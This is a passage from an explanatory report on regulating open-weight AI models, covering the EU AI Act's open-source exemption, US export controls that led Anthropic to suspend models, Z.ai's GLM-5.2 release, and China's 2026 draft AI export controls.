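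The framework partly defends Z.ai's business, but it also concedes that existing safeguards are weak and calls for stricter limits on open models than on closed ones. It recommends outside audits and intensive testing for any open model that surpasses the best closed ones. Critics can now judge Z.ai's next release against this published standard, though nobody can make the company follow it.

### The European exemption for open-source models

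The EU's AI Act relaxes some of its duties for open-source developers. A developer of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, normally has to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It is exempt if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A licence with a revenue-based exception, like that of Mistral Medium 3.5, probably does not qualify.

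The exemption makes sense if outsiders can learn from the published model what they would have learned from the documentation. They can learn some of it, but they cannot tell from the weights how the developer chose its data or tested the model. The summary of the training data provides a little of this missing information.

The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Whatever the model's licence, its developer must evaluate it, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The testing duties are effective if carried out before the weights are published. After publication, the developer cannot see most incidents on other people's machines, and protecting the weights against theft is pointless because anyone can download them.

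Tse and colleagues note that under the EU's rules, anyone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its abilities or systemic risk becomes its provider. This may make a company that adapts an open model answerable for the result, but it does little about an anonymous person who uploads a version without safeguards.

### Export controls before and after publication

Export controls, which require a licence to send certain technology abroad, can be very effective against a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its new models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable 5 came back on 1 July with additional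 safeguards, but Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions later that month (National Law Review, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*).

The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets people do almost anything with it. Lawfare reports that the company advertised it as a model without borders, which any business could run on its own hardware. No government can switch off copies running on other people's hardware. Khawam concludes that once a model is published, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Hosting services and the computing power needed to run the largest models are plausible chokepoints, but controlling them would not stop someone who already has a smaller model on a laptop.

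The Biden administration's export controls on model weights covered only closed models, according to an article in Just Security. The article argues against extending them to open models, on the grounds that such controls would be porous and could disrupt innovation. It recommends that governments instead assess the risk of each model and choose a suitable form of release. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration was not enforcing the Biden controls. Export rules also do not restrict criminals in the developer's own country.

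China has proposed restricting some AI before it is published. On 16 October 2026 its government published draft controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban the export of AI that is highly successful at hacking tasks such as writing and running malicious code. It would also require a licence for the weights of a model that has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or ranks in the top ten on a leaderboard.

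Technology that is already public would be exempt, so the rules would not cover the published weights of GLM-5.3. They might cover a better successor, which gives a developer a reason to publish it before the rules take effect. The government has tried to monitor transfers in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must already register any transfer of the listed technologies.

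The draft's effect on open models is uncertain. Shivam warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the controls could complicate foreign access to these models. However, the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development, which would let a company export as soon as it registers the export, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in the state newspaper Global Times. Colville asks whether the licences will be a formality or a new means of control. Officials can still stop a model's release if they examine it before granting the licence, but if they grant every licence automatically, they will have only a list of models that they can no longer recall.
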